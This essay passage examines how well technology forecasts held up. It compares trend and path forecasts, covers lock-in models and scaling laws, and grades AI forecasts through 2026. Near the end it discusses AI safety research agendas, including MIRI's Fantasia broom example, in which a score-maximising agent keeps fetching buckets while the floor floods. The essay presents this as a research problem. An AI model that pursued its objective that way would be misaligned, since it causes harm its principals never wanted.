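The most serious objection is that people often pick out a trend after it has held. Albright identified computing's steady trends in 2002, when he already knew they had lasted. Forecasters in the late 1960s could see other steep trends. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler pointed to the rising speed of travel, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958 and far more in spacecraft. Passengers today fly no faster than they did in 1970. A forecaster in 2002 would have had the same difficulty telling whether transistor counts or clock speeds would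 keep rising. Cost datasets that favour technologies with falling costs hide this problem.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the numerical trend forecasts in the Bryce sample, because the forecasters chose their trends in advance. Their 48% success rate is a more realistic guide to trend forecasting than Albright's 80%, which comes from the best of nine fields. It is also well above the 16% for expert opinion, though differences in subject may explain part of that gap. The advantage of information technologies is better supported, because it appeared in two separate collections. This difference between fields suggests that a steady trend can make even fairly specific forecasts easier, but it doesn't show how much harder it is to forecast paths than trends within the same field.

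### A study that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question by asking about trends and paths at the same level of difficulty. They would draw technologies at random from a list, so that nobody could favour trends that later held. For each technology, they would ask which of four ranges its cost would fall into in ten years, and which of four designs would lead the market. They would choose the options so that someone who knew only the history of other technologies would give each one a 25% chance.

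The score would measure how far a forecaster improved on that baseline:

information gained = log₂(probability given to the right answer ÷ 25%)

A forecaster who gave the right cost range a 50% chance would gain 1 bit of information, because that doubles the baseline probability of 25%. Giving the right design a 30% chance would gain only 0.26 bits. If a gap like this persisted across many technologies and forecasters, it would show that paths are harder to predict than trends. Different starting odds could not explain the gap, because both questions would have the same baseline, and fixed answers would leave graders little room to be generous.

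The forecasters would have to give numerical probabilities. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that rounding the probabilities in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions consistently made them less accurate.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of Friedman's co-authors, had already run a study of political and economic forecasts with some of these features. His questions had fixed, mutually exclusive answers, so he could compare experts' forecasts with random guesses. Some forecasts looked 25 years ahead, but Muehlhauser notes that even among the 10-year forecasts, only a few had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005. A similar study of technology forecasts would take just as long.

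Regrading old forecasts would be quicker. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, extract and score forecasts from an article by Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 forecasts that Arb had found and gave 7 of those the same score. Better models could sort and grade thousands of old forecasts, but most of the forecasters never said how confident they were. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) proposes inferring the missing probabilities, but Muehlhauser wants to see the method tested more widely before he relies on it.

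## Why totals are easier to forecast than the parts that make them up

No study has compared trend and path forecasts on equal terms, but probability theory and economics give some reasons to expect totals to be easier to forecast. A total can keep growing when one design fails. Errors in forecasting its parts may cancel out, and companies often spend more when progress slows. Small early advantages can also decide which design wins without much effect on the total. Each reason holds only under certain conditions.

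### Several routes to the same result

Suppose engineers have ten ways to make a smaller transistor, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one works is about 89%. A forecaster can be fairly confident that transistors will shrink, but should still expect any particular method to fail.

Predicting which method the industry will use is even harder. On average two of the ten will work, and chip makers may need only one. If all ten are equally promising, each has about a 9% chance of being the one they adopt.

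These figures assume the methods are independent. Suppose instead that all ten need the same new material, which has a 25% chance of becoming available, and that each method has an 80% chance of working if it does. Each method still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 25%.

| Chance of getting the shared material | Chance that each method then works | Overall chance for a named method | Chance that at least one works |
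|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% | 25% |

A forecaster who assesses each method separately gets 20% in every row and cannot tell which row applies. The forecaster must also investigate what the methods have in common. For example, ten companies working on versions of one idea may amount to a single route.

Lithography offered several fairly separate ways to make transistors smaller, so they kept shrinking even though 157 nm light failed and EUV came late. Heat, however, limited clock speed in every processor design.

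### Errors that cancel

When a total has many parts, forecasts that are too high for some parts can offset forecasts that are too low for others. For the average of n equally important parts, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of s:

error of the average = s ÷ √n

If s is 40% and there are 100 parts, the typical error of the average is only 4%. But the parts often share causes, such as a recession or a change in the oil price. Their errors then have a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones:

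error of the average = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.25, the typical error for 100 parts is 20%, five times as large as before. Adding more parts hardly helps, because the error cannot fall below 20%. Most of the clean energy forecasts that Meng and colleagues checked were too high, so averaging them would not have removed the error.

Averaging also does little to make a total predictable if one part makes up most of it. Silicon has about 98% of the solar market, so averaging across cell types cannot explain why solar prices are fairly predictable today. Averaging across many silicon factories may help explain it, but the polysilicon shortage of the 2000s affected most of them at once.

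### Effort that follows the target

A forecast can also influence how hard people work to make it come true. A chip maker that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts every two years must keep up or lose customers, so it has a reason to spend more if progress becomes harder. Gelsinger had this in mind when he called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Research effort has in fact risen enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two quantities:

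yearly growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

*Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (The Register, 2017) reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and that research productivity in the semiconductor industry has fallen by about 6.8% a year. The chip trend held because the number of researchers grew fast enough to offset the fall in productivity.

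According to the formula, density would double about every 36 years instead of every two if productivity were at its recent level and there were only as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Actual progress with a constant workforce would have been faster than this, because engineers would not yet have reached today's harder problems.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating a constant percentage growth rate as normal. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. Measured by the density added, each researcher had become far more productive. This is a fair objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it makes little difference to a forecaster, because Moore's law is a percentage trend and keeping it going took more and more people.

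The figures do not show why companies hired those people. The market for chips was growing, and higher sales would have paid for more research even if Moore had never made his prediction. The industry's joint roadmap is better evidence that the target mattered. Extra effort also does not always succeed, as the industry found with clock speed.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Economists have long known that some markets tend to produce a single winner. Alfred Marshall wrote that when several firms' costs fall as they grow, the market goes to whichever "first gets a good start". W. Brian Arthur modelled how this happens, step by step, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published the model in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

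Arthur assumes increasing returns, meaning a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Makers may learn from experience, for example, or users may benefit from compatible equipment. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

*Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, gives a numerical example. At the start, adopters get 10 points of value from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value.

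At first, all adopters follow their own preference, so each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its popularity is worth over 2 points, which outweighs anyone's preference for B. Everyone then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. B can win in the same way. One of them will eventually get far enough ahead, after about 440 adoptions on average.

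An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one of two technologies will take the market, but can give each only a 50% chance, because the winner depends on the order in which people arrive. Arthur calls such details "historical small events", meaning events too small for the observer's model to include.

Without increasing returns, people would always choose the technology they naturally prefer, so the same random arrivals would average out and A's share would approach one-half. It would typically be about 5 percentage points away from one-half after 100 adoptions and 0.5 points away after 10,000.

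### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is an even simpler model with an unpredictable result. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After n draws the urn holds exactly n + 2 balls, but the number of red balls is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1.

Two draws show why. The chance of drawing red first is 1/2. After a red draw, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

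For n draws, any particular sequence that includes k reds has a probability of:

k! × (n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!

Here k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. There are n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two expressions gives 1 ÷ (n + 1), whatever the value of k.

The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, as Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. Before the first draw, a 90% range for the final share runs from 5% to 95%. If the urn holds 71 red balls and 31 blue ones after 100 draws, the range narrows to about 62–77%. Similarly, a forecast of which design will lead a market can become much more reliable once early sales are known.

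The result depends on the rule for adding balls. In the basic urn, the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the number of balls of that colour. If it were proportional to the square of that number, one colour would eventually take every draw, as *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes. The squared rule is closer to Arthur's model, in which the winner takes the whole market.

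A different change makes the final share predictable, at least in theory. Pemantle notes that if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the share of red always approaches one-half. But halving the average distance from one-half requires multiplying the number of draws by a number with about 150 digits. If each draw instead adds nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, multiplying the number of draws by 32 is enough. A little demand for the less popular design might therefore make no practical difference to which design wins.

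Both models show that shares can be unpredictable even when the total grows steadily, but they don't explain why totals are predictable, because they assume that growth. Each draw from the urn adds one ball, and each new arrival in Arthur's model adopts a technology.

A trend can also depend on which technology wins. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 points at first and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Newcomers choose A because it is better at the time. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 points, but B would have been worth 31 if people had chosen it instead. A forecaster can't predict how good the technology will be by then without knowing which one people will adopt.

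### The dispute over lock-in

In that example, the market settles on the technology that is worse in the long run. This is a case of lock-in, in which an early lead makes a design hard to displace, even by a better one. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people who know about such mistakes can usually avoid them.

An owner of B, for example, can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. With the figures above, payments totaling about 63 points would attract the first 20 adopters. By then B would be worth 10 points, as much as A with no adopters. A hundred adopters would together get 390 points more from B than from A, so the owner could expect to profit. An avoidable mistake can last only if somebody knows that B is better but fails to profit from it, while adopters know little more than what they would get today. Liebowitz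 and Margolis consider this combination unlikely. If nobody could have known that B was better, they regard the choice of A as reasonable at the time.

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was much better came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most. Puffert reports another expert's estimate of about 10%, but accepts that switching would cost more than it is worth.

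Video recorders are a better test of whether an early lead is enough. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years before VHS recorders went on sale there in 1977, but VHS was outselling it within months. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to VHS's longer recording time, which was four hours to Betamax's two. But Puffert describes evidence that popularity mattered too. Manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so, and rental shops later stocked more films for it.

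*More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) cites a laboratory experiment in which people chose between competing platforms. In 60 rounds, they never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a substantial head start. However, people in a laboratory do not have to retrain a workforce or replace expensive machinery.

The width of railway track is stronger evidence for Arthur's model. George Stephenson built his railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that width at coal mines near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's width, although Puffert reports that many engineers would prefer a wider one. As Arthur's model assumes, no company owned a track width that it could profit from promoting, and early builders did not foresee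 how far their lines would connect.

The dispute is mostly about whether markets settle on inferior technologies, which matters less for forecasting. In Arthur's basic model, neither technology is better for everyone, but the winner is still unpredictable. Bozzo (2009) points out that showing QWERTY is not a terrible keyboard does not refute path dependence, the idea that early events can determine later outcomes.

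Still, a forecaster can learn from the critics not to rely on market share alone. Before VHS reached American shops, the electronics company RCA had said publicly that a home recorder needed to run for two hours, and Sony's first Betamax ran for only one. Someone who compared the machines with what buyers wanted could have seen that Sony's lead was vulnerable.

### Designs that level off while the trend continues

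A single design often improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches its limits, forming an S-curve on a chart. If a successor with higher limits takes over in time, the best available performance keeps rising. The line across the tops of the successive curves is called an envelope.

Suppose each design improves tenfold before it levels off, and a successor takes over every ten years. The envelope then rises by 26% a year. If successors take 15 years to arrive, it rises by 17% a year, and if none arrives, it stops rising.

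An engineer who knows one design well may therefore forecast too little progress, because the next design may not share its limits. But a forecaster who extends the envelope assumes that a suitable successor will appear. Passenger travel got faster as people moved from trains to propeller planes and then to jets, but no faster replacement for jets has lasted. An envelope is easy to draw afterwards, when we know which designs took over.

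Increasing returns can also delay a successor. In Arthur's second example, B starts at 4 points, when A may already have reached 19. So a new design often needs customers whom the old one serves badly, as solar cells had on satellites, or backers who will pay for years of development, as EUV had.

### When to distrust a trend

Clock speed shows that a long record is not enough reason to trust a trend. A forecaster also needs to know what has kept the trend going and whether that is likely to continue.

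A trend is fragile if it depends on only a few routes. If two independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36%. With ten such routes, it is 89%. But even ten routes offer little protection if they all need the same material, machine or scientific advance.

Falling investment is another warning sign, but a trend can slow even if investment only stops growing. If research productivity falls by 6.8% a year and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves in about ten years. Forecasters should therefore look at research spending as well as results, because a steady trend may depend on yearly spending increases that cannot continue forever.

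A trend is also less reliable if nobody is trying to improve the quantity it tracks. Airlines compete more on fares than on speed, so they have little reason to pay for faster aircraft. Once chip makers could sell extra cores instead of higher clock speeds, they had less reason to spend heavily on making each core run faster.

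## Which AI forecasts held, and which did not

AI forecasters have relied mainly on the falling price of computation. It is hard to predict from that trend what machines will do with the computation.

### Forecasts based on computing power

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs a billion instructions a second to match the image processing in a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 trillion instructions a second. He extended the trend in computer prices and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. The forecast roughly held. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

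Kurzweil reasoned the same way in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, but he estimated that the brain performs 20,000 trillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computation by 2023. It bought far less. If computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, a 200-fold increase takes 13 years. Two forecasters who agreed exactly about prices could therefore differ by 13 years on when a cheap computer would match a brain.

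Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil foresaw that the leading AI systems of 2026 would get much of their ability from learning to predict text. Moravec expected robots to lead progress in AI, with roughly the mental ability of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. Kurzweil thought engineers would get the software by scanning human brains and working out how they operate.

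Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the broader claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which can use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. He gave no dates and named only two families of method, search and learning. LLMs fit that description well. Yet in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that LLMs are the wrong place to start, because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. His principle was right about the field's general direction, but even he did not derive from it the design that companies went on to build.

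### Bostrom's list of routes

In an article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), described several routes to machines that exceed human intelligence and wrote that "we don't know which of them will get there first".

| Route | What it involves | Comparison with LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic AI | Borrowing some principles of the brain without copying its biology in detail | Partly right. LLMs are neural networks, and developers use reinforcement learning, but the models first learn from text |
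| Mathematics | Working out intelligence from first principles | No leading system came from this route |
| Brute force | Using vast computation in place of insight, for example in genetic algorithms | Partly right. Training uses vast computation, but it does not rely on genetic algorithms |
| Whole brain emulation | Slicing and scanning a human brain, then running a copy on a computer | Far behind. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion |
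| Enhanced humans | Raising human intelligence first, for example by genetic engineering | LLMs arrived without it |

Two of the routes Bostrom listed could be counted as correct on a generous reading, but none of his routes involves learning from human writing, which gave LLMs a broad knowledge of language and human affairs before they could do much else.

Of the routes to AI that Bostrom discussed, neuromorphic AI and brute force came closest to what happened. He considered both undesirable because they could succeed without programmers understanding what they were building. He liked the mathematical route because it would force programmers to have that understanding.

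### Scaling laws

Researchers later found a trend much closer to AI itself than the price of computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how well neural networks of different sizes predicted text. The error fell smoothly as they used more computation:

prediction error = constant × (computation)^(−0.05)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that training with ten times as much computation cuts a language model's prediction error by about 11%. Some of the trends in the paper held over a range of more than ten million to one.

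The best design for following the trend soon changed. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra computation into a larger network. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their model had a quarter as many connections as an earlier one from the same company, used about the same computation and performed better. A forecaster in 2020 could have predicted the error correctly but misjudged how large companies' networks would be two years later.

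It was harder to predict when models would gain particular skills than to predict their error. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But on one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

Part of the difficulty comes from how people score skills. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and one wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the skill. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their argument explains many of the jumps, but a forecaster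 still has to know how many steps a useful task takes and how reliable each must be.

### The 2025 survey

A survey tested whether people could forecast AI skills directly. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They forecast AI's scores on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) at the end of 2025, along with some effects outside the laboratory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

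| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
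| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this score already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among those made before the announcement. In Epoch's figures, forecasts made before the announcement appear to have been about 30 points too low and those made afterwards about 10 points too high, and the average of them all was almost exactly right.

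Revenue forecasts were the furthest off, even though revenue is an aggregate measure. The survey caused part of the error by giving respondents an out-of-date OpenAI figure. The true starting point was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from there, at the high end of what many respondents expected, would have reached only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Revenue seems to be unusually erratic, like the costs of fast-improving technologies.

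Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges for the benchmarks contained the answer, but only 58% of those for revenue did.

These forecasters were not typical, since most had some experience in AI and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts on the research-related benchmarks were about as accurate as those of the forecasters who expected this later. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to settle which group was right about the longer term.

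### What happened in 2026

Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate, mostly because AI progressed faster than people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded his own forecasts alongside those of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions. In August 2025, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

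Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would complete longer tasks. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take skilled humans. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies had passed that by July. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by then.

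Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because the odds of success roughly double in both cases.

Converting FrontierMath scores to odds makes the trend easier to follow, but the forecast still depends on the starting point. The odds rose about 34-fold between the 2% score of late 2024 and the 40.7% score of December 2025. At that rate, the score would have reached about 89% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. A forecaster who started from o3's 24%, only weeks after the 2% score, would have projected about 55%.

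Forecasters have even less data to extrapolate from when a benchmark is new. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every puzzle environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, which is the fairer comparison with March, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Leading models therefore went from under 1% to over 70% in eight months.

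### A detailed scenario and its grades

Benchmark scores are little help in predicting who will build AI or how people will use it. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tried to forecast these things in detail through a story that runs from 2025 to the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for that arrival, though their median estimates were all somewhat later.

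The AI Futures Project graded the first part of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It expressed each numerical result as a pace relative to the scenario's. At a pace of 50%, the world would take a year to cover what the scenario covered in six months. The overall pace was about 65%.

| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
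| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench, where AI scores had to rise 13 points in a few months to match the scenario but rose 2.5. Growth in computation was mostly on pace, although the graders doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

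The 65% figure gives each category equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned computation, which the graders thought was too many. Their own mistakes also affected the grade. METR's time horizon grew at 66% of the forecast pace shown on a graph they had published with the scenario, but the graph contained an error. Growth was 104% of the corrected pace.

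Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace. The scenario correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users, while specialised coding agents would begin to change how programmers worked. It also predicted that companies would update their models frequently instead of finishing one and starting the next, which the graders also judged correct. However, some predictions were easy. A passage about companies writing down rules for their models' behaviour was already true on the day of publication, as AI Futures Project admits. The forecasters also graded their own work, and a verdict such as "fairly accurate" is vague enough to let them grade generously.

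Even so, this was a good result for a detailed path forecast. Over one year, the scenario got much of the design and the route to users right, though it predicted events somewhat too early. It prudently gave the lead to a fictional company, OpenBrain, so it did not really forecast the fourth part of a path, the leading organisation. OpenAI had the highest revenue at the end of 2025, but Todd puts Anthropic's revenue rate by September 2026 at around $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion the scenario gave its leader for that month.

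The short horizon also helped, because a forecaster in April 2025 could already see which products companies were developing, like someone who first looks into the Pólya urn after 100 draws.

In a second grading in August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90%, but they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, so the two grades do not cover the same set. The descriptive predictions for mid-2026 had begun to fail. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. Lifland et al. report no sign of this, though they consider the scenario's gap of about six months between Chinese and American models basically right. They also judge that Anthropic and OpenAI had weaker security than the scenario gave OpenBrain.

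Its largest numerical error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, which the 2025 survey's respondents had also overestimated. Forecasters in both exercises predicted what AI systems could do more accurately than how the public would respond.

The forecasters used these measures to estimate when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. Over two years, the time horizon would then grow about 64-fold instead of 21-fold. He also cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. These and other changes moved his central estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028.

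By August the group had concluded that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. Moravec and Kurzweil had the same problem when they used the brain as a benchmark. The group added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) estimated that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the original scenario.

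### The order in which abilities arrived

A forecaster can also get the pace of progress roughly right and the order of abilities wrong. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. The years below are when the combined forecast gave each task an even chance of being feasible.

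| Ability | Forecast year |
|---|---|
| Reproduce a good machine-learning paper | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 |
| Research and write such a paper | 2042 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 |

Mathematics came near the end of the list. The last question gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example of what would count. These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2023. Later forecasts were also far from the mark:

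- **AI researchers, December 2024.** Their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, Todd reports.
- **An online forecasting site.** Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. Its question requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal.
- **Experts in late 2025.** *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60% chance by 2040, and substantial help from AI is enough to count.
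- **Todd himself.** He had put the chance at 7% by December 2027.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

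The 2023 question asked for a solution "without more input from humans", but Alpöge guided Claude's approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A strict grader might therefore not count the Riemann hypothesis. But the question required solving only one problem from a long list, and according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Human guidance can hardly explain the 24-year difference.

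The survey's dates depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for years and the other half for probabilities, and the two groups' forecasts for AI that does every task better than people were 17 and 34 years away. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116. Each person also dated only four of the 39 tasks, so nobody ranked the whole list.

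But respondents got the order wrong in the same way elsewhere in the survey. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected robots to fold laundry and assemble LEGO before AI could win the Putnam mathematics contest for university students. Respondents most often named "computer and mathematical" occupations as the last that AI would automate.

Moravec warned in 1988 that adult tests of reasoning are fairly easy for computers, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old are very hard. Training methods probably widened the gap. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can reward a model for correct answers millions of times without paying a person to check each one. A robot learning to wire a house needs real walls or a very good simulation of them. Yet the researchers who answered the 2023 survey had access to the same reasoning,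 and they knew the methods better than almost anyone.

Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Good scores on the first kind turned out to be an early sign of progress on the second. AI solved its first Millennium problem 14 years before the survey's date for AI wiring a house. Because the survey's forecasts put house wiring before Millennium problems, a government that used them to decide whose training to rethink first would have started with electricians.

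## Safety research that depends on how AI systems are built

Safety researchers also have to decide which kind of AI to prepare for. Some methods would be useful for almost any system, but others work only if the system has a certain structure or if its developers trained it in a certain way. If companies build AI differently, this path-specific work keeps only part of its value, a share called its transfer.

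### Two early research agendas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, spent much of the 2010s on the mathematics of idealised agents. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals. MIRI's researchers asked, for example, how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved.

MIRI's researchers thought mainstream AI research left questions about reasoning open even when its programs worked. For example, a neural network can learn to guess which theorems are true, but its designers still don't know what makes a guess reasonable. The researchers preferred programs like minimax, a procedure for games such as chess that picks the move with the best result against the strongest possible reply. Anyone who understands minimax can explain why the program made a move. MIRI hoped to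 find equally clear principles for intelligence in general, and assumed people could build AI from them.

MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* takes one of its examples from the film Fantasia, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. If it is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, and another bucket would make it 99.9% sure, it fetches another bucket, even if the floor is already flooded.

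This reasoning applies whether the broom runs on a neural network or on hand-written rules, but it assumes that the broom maximises a score. It is less clear how well the reasoning applies to an LLM, which first learns to predict text. So even very abstract safety research can depend on how an AI system is built.

MIRI also prepared for a different path. Taylor (2016) described eight research areas for systems that learn from data. Some dealt with telling a system what people want, and others with limiting the harm when people get this wrong. Solutions had to work for systems far more capable than those of 2016, so one that relied on a system never discovering a certain fact was not good enough for the long term.

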